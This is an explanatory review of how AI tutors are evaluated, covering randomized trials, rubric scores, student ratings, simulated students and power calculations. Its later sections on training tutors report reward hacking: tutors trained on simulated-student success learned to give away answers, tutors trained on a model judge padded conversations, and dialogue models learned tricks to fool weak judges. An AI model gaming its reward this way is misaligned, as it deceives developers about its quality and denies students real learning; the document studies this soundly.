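In summer 2026, 2,383 adults, most of them aged 18 to 24, took part in a trial for $50 a session. Each took a 27-question test written to match the quantitative or the verbal part of the GRE and spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes. They then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor or, in the control group, watching unrelated educational videos. Afterward, they took a second test with different questions and no help. The researchers swapped the order of the two tests for about half the students, so that an easier second test wouldn't be mistaken for learning.

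The AI tutors were ordinary language models with short instructions. They received the student's first test, planned the lesson, wrote practice problems and taught by typed chat. The human tutors had either written GRE questions professionally or tutored for at least five years, and they taught by video call.

A separate group of 51 expert tutors compared the AI tutors' lesson plans 2,028 times. Each time, they saw two plans for the same student, without the models' names, and chose the one they preferred on each of eight criteria, such as the order of topics and the accuracy of the practice problems. Software, not the experts, scored the conversations by searching the transcripts for six features, including whether the tutor asked the student to explain something, asked for an attempt early on, and checked the student's reasoning at least twice. A tutor's transcript score is the percentage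 of sessions with each feature, averaged over the six features.

| Tutor | Learning gain, in percentage points (95% interval) | Transcript score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, extra-high reasoning | 16.0 (13.7 to 18.4) | 87 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 15.7 (13.4 to 17.9) | 71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.4 (13.1 to 17.8) | 69 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14.3 (11.8 to 16.7) | 66 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 14.1 (12.0 to 16.2) | 68 |
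| Opus 4.8, reasoning off | 13.6 (11.3 to 16.0) | 86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.5 (11.1 to 15.9) | 74 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.1 (10.7 to 15.5) | 71 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 13.0 (10.9 to 15.0) | 73 |
| Opus 5 | 12.6 (9.8 to 15.4) | 89 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 12.2 (9.8 to 14.5) | 82 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 12.1 (9.7 to 14.5) | 66 |
| Human tutors | 14.9 (12.4 to 17.3) | 61 |
| No tutoring | 7.8 (5.8 to 9.7) | |

Both kinds of rating separated the AI tutors clearly. Experts' preferences on lesson planning put Opus 5 significantly apart from 9 of the 12 other entries, and transcript scores grouped the models by company, with no overlap between companies. Learning gains did not separate them. A test for any difference in gains among the 12 tutors gave p = .755, which is nowhere near significant. (That value includes a correction for running three such tests. Without it, the published estimates imply a p-value of roughly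 .27.)

Opus 5 had the highest transcript score and the tenth-highest gain. The human tutors had the lowest transcript score but a higher average gain than nine of the AI tutors. The scoring rules were designed for typed chat, however, and may not work well on speech.

*StudentBench* does not report how learning gains correlate with the expert rankings or the transcript scores. Its appendices correlate gains only with cost, reply time and the number of messages students sent. The published figures are enough to calculate the rank correlation between gains and transcript scores, which is −0.01 across the 12 AI tutors.

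### Why the ratings could still be right

It would be easy to conclude that the ratings have nothing to do with learning, but the study was too small to show this. Individual gains varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 16.4 points, and each AI tutor had about 160 sessions. The smallest true difference between two tutors that such a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting is

2.8 × 16.4 × √(2/160) = 5.1 points.

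Adjusting for students' first scores lowers the detectable difference only to about 4.8 points. AI tutoring had an advantage of 6.15 points over no tutoring, so a tutor would have to provide little of that benefit for the study to reliably distinguish it from a typical one. A strict correction for comparing all 66 pairs of tutors raises the detectable difference to about 7.7 points, which is more than the entire benefit.

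The best and worst of the 12 tutors in the table are 3.9 points apart, which is about the gap expected by chance if all were equally good. The reliability of the tutors' average gains is only about 0.18. The true standard deviation between tutors could plausibly be from 0 to about 1.9 points.

The measured gains have a reliability of 0.18, so even a rubric that ranked the tutors perfectly by their true effect on learning would be expected to correlate with those gains at only √0.18, or 0.42. With 12 tutors, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant. The result is therefore compatible with a useless rubric, with a perfect one, and with the correlation of about 0.35 found for teachers in math. The prediction that rubrics and learning gains will rank AI tutors differently remains untested.

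The expert ratings did predict how often students disputed the answers to practice problems, which they could do by pressing a button. Students disputed fewer answers from tutors whose practice problems the experts preferred (a rank correlation of 0.77 across 11 tutors). Students disputed about 11 percent of GPT-5.4 mini's quantitative answers, the highest rate of any tutor. Yet they gained 13.0 points with GPT-5.4 mini, close to the average, so any harm from bad answers was too small for this study to detect.

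The researchers also tested teaching style more directly by writing longer instructions that told the tutor to let students attempt a problem before getting hints, guide them to find their own mistakes and ask for explanations, much as the benchmark rubrics recommend. The longer instructions also had more detail about the GRE. In a pilot, students gained 14.3 points when both planning and tutoring used the short instructions and 8.9 points when both used the long ones. In later groups with two other models, students gained more with the long instructions (18.8 versus 15.3 points with Opus 5, and 19.2 versus 14.7 with Gemini 3.6 Flash). After adjustment, none of these differences was significant for any single tutor, and the later comparison wasn't randomized. Looking at only the pilot or only the later groups would probably lead to opposite conclusions about whether the recommended style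 helps learning.

### The comparison with human tutors

*StudentBench* found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. Students of AI tutors gained 0.58 points less than students of human tutors, with a 90 percent interval from 2.18 points less to 1.03 more. The researchers had decided to call the two equivalent if the whole interval lay within 4.09 points of zero.

This margin is generous. Human tutoring beat no tutoring by 7.04 points, so an AI tutor that was 4 points worse than a human would lose more than half of that benefit and still be within the margin. This hardly matters for the average of all the AI tutors, because its interval is much narrower than the margin, but it matters more for single models. Gemma 4 31B passed the equivalence test at about 1/918 of the human cost per point gained, but its interval extends to 3.9 points worse than human tutors. In the verbal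 section, students of human tutors gained 2.2 points more than students of AI tutors, and the equivalence test failed.

The human results also depend on few tutors. Only nine taught in each section, and each tutor's strengths and weaknesses affect all of that tutor's students. When the researchers grouped sessions that had a tutor or a student in common, they found only seven independent clusters, one of which contained 102 of the 140 human sessions. Equivalence still held when they dropped students who had taken both sections, and when they dropped each human tutor in turn. It did not hold in either section in a simpler check that didn't adjust for the first test. The finding is reasonable evidence about these tutors, but weak evidence about expert tutors in general.

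Handshake AI funded the study, and the participants came from Handshake's platform. The researchers have published the data and code, so outsiders can check the analysis or correlate the expert rankings with learning gains.

No group practiced GRE problems for an hour without a tutor, so nobody knows how much of the 6.15 points came from teaching and how much from practice. If most of it came from practice, good and bad teaching may differ by only a point or two, which would make it even harder to check rubrics against gains. The study also had no delayed test, so a tutor that drills a trick for that day's questions could look as good as one whose students still understand the topic a month later.

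### Practice scores, quizzes and exams

Measuring students too early can reverse a result. *StudentBench* summarizes a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in high school mathematics, in which students who had AI help without safeguards did better during practice than students without AI, but worse on a later exam taken without it. Safeguards designed for tutoring may reduce the harm.

Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, found a similar pattern across the causal studies available by late 2025. AI improved students' work while they had access to it, but effects were mixed when researchers tested students without it.

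*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports a trial that Google and the learning platform Eedi ran with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. Students who got a math question wrong received either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. For each chat, the platform randomly chose either a human tutor or Google's LearnLM model. A human tutor checked every LearnLM message before it was sent. Google and Eedi used three measures, each further removed from the help students received.

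| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the same question correctly on a second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Answered that question or a follow-up correctly | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Answered the first question on the next topic correctly | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Human tutors beat written hints by 26 points on the second try but by less than 5 points on the next topic. Part of the early advantage probably came from students learning the answer to one question. Second-try results also don't help compare the two kinds of tutoring, because more than 90 percent of students succeeded with either.

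On the next topic, students tutored by LearnLM scored 5.5 points higher than those tutored by humans, with an interval from −1.4 to 12.4. The researchers estimated a 93.6 percent probability that LearnLM was truly better, which is encouraging but not conclusive. Detecting a difference of 5.5 points with 80 percent probability would take about 1,200 sessions with each kind of tutor, and the published intervals imply that the trial had 350 to 400.

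The results also reflect the combined work of the model and the tutors who supervised it. The tutors sent 74.4 percent of LearnLM's messages unchanged. The most common reason for editing the rest, given for 44.3 percent of edits, was to adjust the pace before a student became exasperated, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the student had lost patience. A rater who scored LearnLM's drafts would therefore have seen more persistent questioning than the students did.

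Holding back help does not always lead to more learning. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, randomly assigned 334 university students to study for a paid exam with either a textbook alone or a textbook and an AI tutor. Access to the tutor raised exam scores by 0.23 SD. Students who could use it from the start did significantly better than those who first had to read on their own. A rubric that always rewards making students struggle first might have rated delayed access higher, even though it led to lower exam scores.

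Other university trials have had mixed results on whether AI tutors help. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) reports an advantage for a carefully structured physics tutor over a well-designed class. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* found no significant difference between students with an AI tutor and students with conventional instruction in an introductory marketing course. The trials differed in subject, tutor design and comparison group, so their results don't contradict each other.

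### Coded teaching moves and student mastery

Tutor CoPilot suggests replies that human tutors can edit or ignore. It is not an AI tutor, but its trial is one of the few large ones that measured both teaching and learning. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) randomly gave the tool to about half of 783 tutors at FEV Tutor, a company that teaches by online chat. The tutors worked with 1,013 American students in grades 3 to 6 for about seven weeks.

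At the end of a lesson, students could take a short quiz called an exit ticket, which they had to pass before moving on. They passed in 66 percent of sessions when their tutor had the tool and 62 percent when the tutor did not. Language models trained on labeled examples classified about 241,000 tutor messages by teaching strategy. Tutors with the tool were about 10 percent more likely to ask students to explain their thinking and about 10 percent less likely to give generic praise such as "That's a good try!"

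In this randomized trial, teaching that most rubrics would score higher was accompanied by better results, but the changes in teaching were small. Tutors sent about 58 messages per session, and about 3 percent of those messages asked for an explanation. A 10 percent increase adds one such request about every six sessions, which seems too little to explain four extra passes in every hundred sessions. The tool may have helped in ways that the categories missed, such as by making explanations clearer. Wang and colleagues call their evidence on strategies suggestive because they randomized access to the tool, not the use of any particular strategy.

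A less prominent result supports observation scores more directly. FEV Tutor already rated its tutors by having people score a random sample of their sessions with the company's rubric. Among tutors without the tool, the pass rate was 56 percent for students of the lowest-rated third and 62 percent for students overall. The platform matched students to tutors almost at random, so the lowest-rated tutors probably didn't just get weaker students. Among the lowest-rated tutors who had the tool, the students' pass rate was 65 percent. The rubric apparently identified tutors whose students learned less and whom the tool could help most.

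Wang and colleagues had originally registered a year-end math test, not the exit ticket, as their main outcome, but students switched between tutors with and without the tool so often that the two groups hardly differed in exposure to it. They found no significant effect on the year-end test. They estimate from the usual link between exit tickets and test scores that a full year with the tool might add 0.024 SD. This assumes that an extra pass due to the tool reflects as much learning as any other pass.

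### Students who don't use the tutor

Raters can only score tutoring conversations that take place. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The students were behind in math and already had an extra daily math period. Some were randomly assigned to spend that period on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, which Khan Academy had set up to coach them without giving answers. The others did their usual remedial work, often with other online programs.

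Assigning students to use Khan Academy raised their math scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations (SD) over a school year, and the researchers estimate a gain of 0.14 SD for students who took part actively all year. Earlier studies had found similar gains from Khan Academy without an AI tutor.

Nearly all of the students (96 percent) used Khanmigo at some point, but most used it little. The median student wrote to it on one practice day in three, and in just 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they got something wrong. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Barshay (2026) reports in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* that many students tried to get answers from the tutor and largely stopped using it when it replied with questions or hints.

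Khanmigo's replies could have earned excellent scores for withholding answers, but withholding them may be part of why students stopped reading the replies. A benchmark that uses fixed transcripts, or a simulated student who always writes back, would not detect that students stop reading.

Barshay concludes that Khanmigo "didn't add anything". This is plausible, but the trial didn't test it directly, because no group used Khan Academy with Khanmigo turned off. The comparison with earlier studies involves different students and schools, so it could easily miss a small benefit. Khan Academy has redesigned the tutor since the trial. It now opens automatically after a wrong answer, and founder Sal Khan plans to give students credit for working through mistakes with it.

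When students rarely use a good AI tutor, its effect is hard to detect. Suppose that discussing every mistake with the tutor would raise scores by 0.25 SD, and that the benefit is proportional to the share of mistakes discussed. If students discuss only 17 percent of their mistakes, the average effect is about 0.04 SD. The number of students needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so the trial would need about 35 times as many students as one in which they discussed every mistake.

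*StudentBench* avoided most of this problem by paying participants and excluding AI sessions with fewer than three student messages or five attempts at practice problems. That is a sensible way to measure what an hour of real tutoring can do, but it reveals little about what happens when a school merely offers the tutor. Researchers can't isolate the effect of real tutoring in a school trial by looking only at keen users, because those students may differ in other ways. For example, students in Arizona who solved at least two problems a week with a tutor called Goblins scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Barshay (2026) points out in *Same researcher, opposite results* that they may just have been more motivated.

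### The Maryland trial and its critics

One recent trial found that offering an AI tutor lowered students' grades and participation. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland in fall 2025. They randomly chose which of 30 instructors would add a GPT-4o study assistant to their course websites. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower in those with the assistant, and recorded participation in online activities, such as quizzes and discussions, was 0.90 SD lower. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower, which was not significant at the 5 percent level. The abstract of the working paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gives only the 0.37 SD figure for grades.

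Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, replies that only about 15 percent of students with access to the assistant ever tried it, and about 40 percent of those had a single session. The assistant also did little tutoring. It answered questions directly by default, and at the end of the term only two instructors had it set to guide students toward an answer instead.

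A short calculation supports his objection. If the assistant lowered grades only for the students who used it, an average loss of 0.37 SD among all students implies a loss of about 2.5 SD per user. That would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1 percent, often after one session. The implied loss in participation is 6 SD, and neither loss is believable.

The assistant could have affected students who never opened it, for example if instructors changed their courses in response to it. Liu and colleagues suggest that it displaced other ways of engaging with the course, and users reported asking their instructors fewer questions. But displacement doesn't explain much if 85 percent of students weren't users. The two groups of instructors may also have differed by chance. Some instructors grade more strictly or set fewer online activities than others, and randomizing 30 people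 will not reliably balance these differences. If a tenth of the variation in grades comes from differences between instructors, a simple comparison of 15 instructors with 15 others can reliably detect only effects of about 0.34 SD or more. Comparing sections of the same course should make the estimate more precise, but it also leaves fewer instructors to compare.

Final grades are a poor measure of learning because instructors may set and mark their own assessments. A common exam, marked by people who didn't know which sections had the assistant, would have removed one source of doubt. The trial is stronger evidence that students ignored this assistant than that it harmed them.

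### How many students each question takes

Fairly small outcome trials can settle some questions about AI tutors, but other questions need far more students than any of these trials had. The table uses the spread of gains in *StudentBench* and an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. It assumes that researchers randomize individual students and that the students actually use the tutor.

| Question | Assumed true effect | Students needed |
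|---|---|---|
| Is an hour with this tutor better than no tutoring? | 6 points | About 120 in each group |
| Is one tutor better than another? | 3 points | About 470 per tutor |
| Is one tutor better than another? | 1 point | About 4,200 per tutor |
| Do rubric scores predict gains across tutors? | Correlation of 0.7 | About 11,500 (23 tutors, 500 students each) |
| Do rubric scores predict gains across tutors? | Correlation of 0.35 | About 48,500 (97 tutors, 500 students each) |

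The last two rows assume that tutors' true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point. At 2 points, slightly above the largest spread that *StudentBench* makes plausible, a quarter as many students would be enough. Both rows also assume that the rubric scores contain no noise, so a real study would need more tutors.

Researchers could reduce these numbers by including deliberately bad tutors, such as one that makes frequent errors or recites answers. The rubric would then probably correlate better with gains, but this would mostly show that it can identify terrible tutors. That is useful for screening but doesn't help a school choose between two good tutors.

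A cheaper way to test a rubric is to change one behavior that it rewards. A developer could build two versions of the same tutor that differ only in whether they ask the student for an attempt before explaining, confirm that raters score them differently, and randomly assign students to one or the other. With about 940 students in total, the trial would probably detect a difference of 3 points. It would show whether the behavior itself helps students learn, which a correlation across 97 tutors could not. The result would apply only to one model and one kind of student, so an important criterion would need several such trials.

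The same students could take another unaided test a month later. If 30 percent of them didn't return, the trial would need to start with about 1,340 students instead of 940. Researchers would also need to check whether one version of the tutor lost more of its weaker students than the other, since that alone could raise its average score.

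## Student reactions and simulated students as substitutes for learning

A developer who changes a tutor's instructions every week can't run a trial with hundreds of students each time. It is quicker to ask students to rate the tutor's replies, to log what they do after reading them, or to have a language model play the student, which can answer questions within seconds. These measures help only if real students learn more from the tutors that score better on them.

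### Ratings and likes

Students can misjudge how much they are learning. In a 2019 experiment, Louis Deslauriers and colleagues at Harvard randomly assigned physics students to a polished lecture or to a class where they worked on the same material in small groups. The students who worked in groups did better on a test afterward but felt they had learned less. A polished lecture is easy to follow, and struggling with a problem can feel like failing to understand it.

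In 2010, the economists Scott Carrell and James West published a longer-term comparison using data from the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random and gives everyone in a course the same exam. Professors whose students did well in an introductory course got better student evaluations, but those students tended to do worse in later courses that built on it. The evaluations were therefore misleading about lasting knowledge, although they were a reasonable guide to performance on the first exam.

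Neither study involved AI tutors, and student opinion is sometimes informative. In the MET project, a detailed student survey predicted math gains better than any observation instrument did. But many AI products collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which is much cruder than a detailed survey.

Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, studied these rating buttons in a university's online English course. Software wrote 144,790 comments on language errors in 20,255 essay drafts by 1,899 students. The students viewed 19,470 of the comments and rated about 600. Half of the students never opened the grammar feedback. Only 259 students rated anything, and 92 percent of the ratings were likes, so students were about as reluctant to criticize as the principals who rated American teachers.

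Four experienced teachers then scored 295 of the comments that students had viewed or rated. On a five-point scale, the teachers gave an average of 4.12 to comments students liked, 3.83 to comments students disliked and 4.04 to comments students viewed without rating. The differences were not statistically significant, and Coyne and colleagues conclude that teachers and students were judging different things.

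That may be true, but this test could easily have missed a real link. Students gave only 45 dislikes in the whole course, and the teachers agreed only moderately with each other about overall quality (0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Teachers and students agreed better about whole systems than about single comments. The table uses a balanced sample of comments for the teachers' scores.

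| How the software wrote its comments | Teachers' average score | Share of student ratings that were likes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 3.14 | 90.0% |
| Language model, one comment per edit | 4.36 | 93.1% |
| Language model, simple instructions | 4.51 | 95.2% |

The systems rank in the same order in both columns, but likes separate them much less clearly. It takes about 430 ratings per system to reliably tell a like rate of 90 percent from one of 95 percent, and no system got more than 261. The teachers' scores also showed what was wrong with the templates, which explained the error in only 28 percent of cases, compared with 98 or 99 percent for the language models.

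### What students do with feedback

Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, studied students' actions instead of their opinions. They analyzed 10,235 code submissions from an introductory programming course at Berkeley. Whenever a student's program failed a test, an AI tutor wrote feedback, and the student could revise the code and resubmit it without penalty.

A language model compared each student's code before and after the feedback. For each sentence of feedback, it judged whether the student had acted on it and, if so, whether they had made the suggested change correctly. The same model scored the feedback on the eight criteria that Maurya and colleagues developed for math tutors.

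Students acted more often on feedback that met the rubric's criteria. But meeting most criteria made little difference to whether students applied the feedback correctly. The clear exception was revealing the answer, which the rubric counts as a fault.

| Tutor | Applied correctly when the reply revealed the answer | Applied correctly when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Fall 2024 version | 67.8% | 50.9% |
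| Fall 2025 version | 79.4% | 53.0% |

A developer who chose tutors by this success rate would therefore favor those that hand over the solution. Niousha and colleagues suspect that students were copying. In the fractions example, a pupil who reads that the answer is 5/6 can write 5/6 without knowing what a common denominator is. (The 79.4 percent rests on at most about 25 replies, because the 2025 tutor almost never revealed the answer.)

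The 2025 tutor looked for common misconceptions before writing its feedback. The share of its sentences that students acted on was 9 to 21 percentage points higher on all five assignments. Students also applied its advice correctly much more often on the first two assignments, but not on the later ones. On the fourth, the rate fell from 60 to 56 percent. These comparisons involve different students in different years, so the tutor may not have caused the changes. The method also can't distinguish a student who followed the feedback from one who ignored it and happened to fix the same bug.

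Niousha and colleagues argue that these measures of use are more closely associated with students' own ratings of helpfulness than rubric scores are. But their statistical models fit about equally well with either set of predictors. On a scale where 0 means no improvement over a model without predictors, the model with rubric scores reached 0.0048, the model with measures of use reached 0.0047, and a model with both reached 0.0064. None of these models explains much about why a student found a reply helpful.

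Measures of use are better for finding failures than for demonstrating success. Feedback that students ignore is unlikely to help them, as the Khanmigo trial in Tennessee suggested, so low use is a good reason to redesign a tutor. But students may use a tutor often only because it does their work for them. Finding out whether they have learned requires a test they take without the tutor, which the Berkeley study did not include.

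### Training a tutor on a simulated student's answers

Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 14 used a simulated student. Researchers can test thousands of tutors on a simulated student in a day, and can restart it from the same point to compare different replies.

The simplest approach is to predict whether the student's next answer will be right. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, collected several possible tutor replies at each point in a set of math conversations. One model estimated the probability y that the student would answer correctly after each reply. GPT-4o gave the reply a rubric score r, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The combined score was

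λy + (1 − λ)r,

where λ sets how much weight the predicted answer gets. With λ at 0.5, they trained a small Llama model to prefer the reply with the higher combined score.

The trained tutor's replies had an average predicted success rate of 65 percent, compared with 49 percent for replies from GPT-4o and 45 percent for those from human tutors. The trained tutor and GPT-4o had about the same rubric scores.

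In one example, a student was confused about the profit on strawberries that cost $50 a dozen and sold for $30 a half dozen. The human tutor pointed out that the strawberries cost money to buy and told the student to try again. The predicted success rate after this reply was 33 percent. It was 84 percent when the trained tutor instead asked the student to divide $50 by 2.

Any tutor can raise this score by asking easier questions. Breaking a problem into steps is often good teaching, but in the fractions example, "What is 3 + 2?" would nearly guarantee a correct answer and might teach the pupil nothing.

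There is also little evidence that the predictions hold for real students. In the conversations, human tutors taught GPT-3.5, which played the student, so the prediction model learned to predict GPT-3.5's answers. Two university students ranked replies by how likely each was to lead to a correct answer. On average they ranked the trained tutor's replies best, but their rankings barely agreed with each other (Kendall's τ = 0.06) or with the model's predictions (τ = 0.08).

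Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a tutor on whole conversations. A Llama model played the student and tried each math problem several times after talking to the tutor. If s is the share of those attempts that were correct, the tutor's reward was

- s, if the model judges accepted the conversation
- s − λ, if any judge objected that the tutor had leaked the answer or been unhelpful

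Suppose the penalty λ for giving away the answer is 0.5. A tutor that gives away the answer, and whose student then gets it right every time, earns a reward of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A tutor that guides the student without leaking the answer, and whose student then succeeds 60 percent of the time, earns 0.6. Without the penalty, the first tutor would earn the higher reward, 1.

| Tutor | Rise in the simulated student's success rate | Conversations that gave away the solution |
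|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained, no penalty | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained, penalty of 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| Trained, penalty of 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| Trained, penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |
| Google's LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 points | 0.9% |

The tutor that was trained only on the student's success learned to give away the answer in nine out of ten conversations. Penalties mostly fixed this but somewhat reduced the student's success. However, a penalty of 1 led to more leaked answers than a penalty of 0.75.

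It is unclear what we can conclude about learning from the middle column. The simulated student doesn't learn in the usual sense, because training never changes it and it can still read the whole conversation when it retries the problem. This is like giving a real pupil a one-question test with the tutor's notes on the desk.

LearnLM scored low with a simulated student, and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that it may be too strict about withholding answers. Yet in the UK trial, students who chatted with a supervised LearnLM did at least as well on the next topic as students with human tutors. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because people checked every LearnLM message in the trial and the version may have been different. But the low score is weak evidence that real students would learn little.

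### Three tests for a simulated student

Adak and colleagues divide the validation of simulated students into behavior, ability and reactions to what the tutor does. A simulator could be valid in any one of these respects and not in the others.

**Realistic errors.** A tutor can practice diagnosing mistakes only if the simulated student makes the mistakes that real students make. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) had language models write the student's next message in real online conversations between human tutors and middle school students. When the real student had made an error, models with ordinary instructions to act like a student made the same error only 1 to 3 percent of the time. Models trained on real conversations did so 5 to 8 percent of the time. Even a model given a summary of how the student behaved in that same conversation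 did so only 19 percent of the time.

The models that had only instructions also gave too many correct answers. With an example conversation to imitate, GPT-4.1 still averaged 11 words per message, while real students averaged 4. No simulation can match a real student perfectly, because the same student might make a different mistake on another day, and Scarlatos and colleagues don't know the highest score possible. Still, a tutor that practices on these simulated students will rarely encounter the errors it most needs to handle.

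A simulated student needs more than realistic messages to substitute for a real one. In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simulator whose messages experts could tell from real students' only 62 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. But a message can be typical of students in general and still be wrong for a particular student. Simulated conversations can also differ from real ones in ways that single messages don't show. *How Real Is AI Tutoring?* (2025) reports that human tutoring conversations centered on questions, factual answers and feedback, while simulated ones centered on explanations followed by simple responses.

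**Calibrated ability.** A simulated weak student should get more questions wrong than a simulated strong one, and the gap should be about as large as it is between real students. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) tests this by dividing real students into thirds by accuracy and comparing each third with its simulated counterparts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each third.

| Dataset | Real students | Language model told to role-play them | HACHIMI-II |
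|---|---|---|---|
| XES3G5M | 74 / 85 / 93 | 50 / 50 / 50 | 74 / 84 / 92 |
| Eedi | 34 / 58 / 81 | 59 / 59 / 59 | 42 / 61 / 75 |
| ENEM | 22 / 39 / 61 | 83 / 83 / 83 | 15 / 39 / 68 |

The role-playing model performed equally well whichever student it was playing. On one dataset it did worse than the weakest real students, and on another it did better than the strongest. A developer who used it to check whether a tutor suits struggling students would in effect be testing the tutor on the same student several times. HACHIMI-II came within 8 points of the real students in every group, so this problem looks solvable.

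The most important test of a simulated student for comparing tutors is whether it changes realistically in response to different tutor moves. A simulated student could make the same mistakes as real students and still respond equally well to a good explanation and a bad one.

*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate simulator for each of 60 real learners of chess, English writing or math. It measured how well each simulator reproduced its learner's responses and how often the simulator corrected a mistake after reading a tutor's guidance. In chess, the simulators predicted a player's actual move 51 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for GPT-5.4 playing the student. After guidance, the simulators switched to the correct move 91 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for GPT-5.4.

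However, Yang and colleagues compare the simulator's answer after guidance with the correct answer, not with what the real learner did next. A simulator that always followed good advice would score 100 percent, though no real student always does so. They chose this measure because a simulator that ignores guidance is useless for training a tutor. It shows that the simulator can follow advice, but not whether the same advice would have worked for the real learner.

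A better test would check whether a simulator can reproduce the results of a trial that randomly assigned real students to different kinds of help, without having seen those results. In the UK trial, human tutors beat written hints by a wide margin on a second try at the same question but only narrowly on the next topic. A good simulator should reproduce both gaps. None of these simulator studies includes such a test.

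### What happens when developers train on a score

Chang and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on the prediction that a score becomes a worse guide to learning once developers train tutors on it. They trained a tutor on scores from a model judge. After each complete conversation with a simulated student, the judge scored the tutor on eight criteria, including guidance, adapting to the student and not leaking the answer.

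It makes sense to check whether a judge agrees with teachers before training on it. The study's judge agreed with experienced teachers on which of two conversations was better in 82 percent of 300 pairs, and in 69 percent of the closest pairs. The scoring model from MathTutorBench agreed in only 51 percent, about chance, though its developers designed it to compare single replies.

When Chang and colleagues started training on their judge's scores, the tutor's average score rose from 81.5 to 88.6 out of 100. The average conversation also grew from 6.8 to 16.7 rounds, probably because a longer conversation offers more chances to show guidance. Real students might well have given up, but the total score did not reflect this problem. After the researchers improved how they combined the criteria and added a penalty for length, conversations shrank to 6.9 rounds and the average score reached 92.9.

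Gemini 3.1 Pro, a judge that had no part in the training, also found these gains, scoring the finished tutor at 84.2 and the original model at 69.1. Teachers who compared complete conversations without knowing which tutor was which preferred the trained tutor about two-thirds of the time. The score clearly still had some meaning. But the teachers were reading conversations with simulated students, so their preferences don't show whether real students would have learned more, or even stayed to the end.

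Training on a weak judge can go much worse. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), which is not about tutoring, describes models that learned to write extremely long replies, repeat earlier messages and offer several alternative replies in parentheses. These tricks worked less well on a stronger judge not used in training. When the researchers filtered out some of the tricks and added a length-based reward, the models learned others.

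Yang and colleagues studied a related problem by training chess tutors on the moves that simulated students made after reading the tutor's advice. Eight competitive players checked the tutors' replies for misleading errors, making 74 judgments per tutor, with some replies judged by more than one player. They found no misleading error in 76 percent of judgments for the untrained tutor, 72 percent for the tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student, and 90 percent for the tutor trained with StudentSim. The first two differ by only three judgments, which could easily be chance. The improvement with StudentSim is larger, but that tutor's reward also penalized incorrect descriptions of the board, which may account for much of the improvement.

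These results only partly confirm the prediction. Tutors exploit what a score leaves out, by leaking answers or prolonging the conversation. Developers can correct the tricks they notice, and a judge that wasn't used in training helps them notice more. But none of these training studies tested real students, so we still don't know whether training weakens the link between rubric scores and learning. A direct test would randomly assign students to the tutor from before or after training, then give them all an exam to take without help.

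### Adaptive practice and an unaided exam

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, also used a model of the student to improve a tutoring system, but judged it by a real exam. Their experiment was part of a five-month Python course in ten high schools in Taipei. All students had the same lessons and chatbot, which had instructions not to give answers until a student had made a real effort. The researchers randomly assigned students to receive practice problems either in a fixed order, from easy to hard, or in an order an algorithm chose for each student.

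The algorithm models a student with only three numbers, which represent how well the student performs at the start, how well the student could eventually perform, and how fast the student learns. After each problem, a language model estimates how many serious attempts the student made and how productive the chat was, and the algorithm updates the three numbers. It then simulates many possible sequences of future problems, picks the one with the best predicted result, and gives the student the first problem in it. The researchers set some of the student model's parameters using data from real students in a pilot study.

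At the end of the course, students took a written exam in person, without devices, and outside graders marked it. Students with the adaptive order scored 0.15 SD higher, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.02 to 0.28. That would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Chung and colleagues equate the gain with six to nine months of schooling, but this conversion comes from broader studies of learning and is hard to apply to a five-month programming course. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students who took part and excludes the rest for reasons such as dropping out or suspected cheating. Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups.

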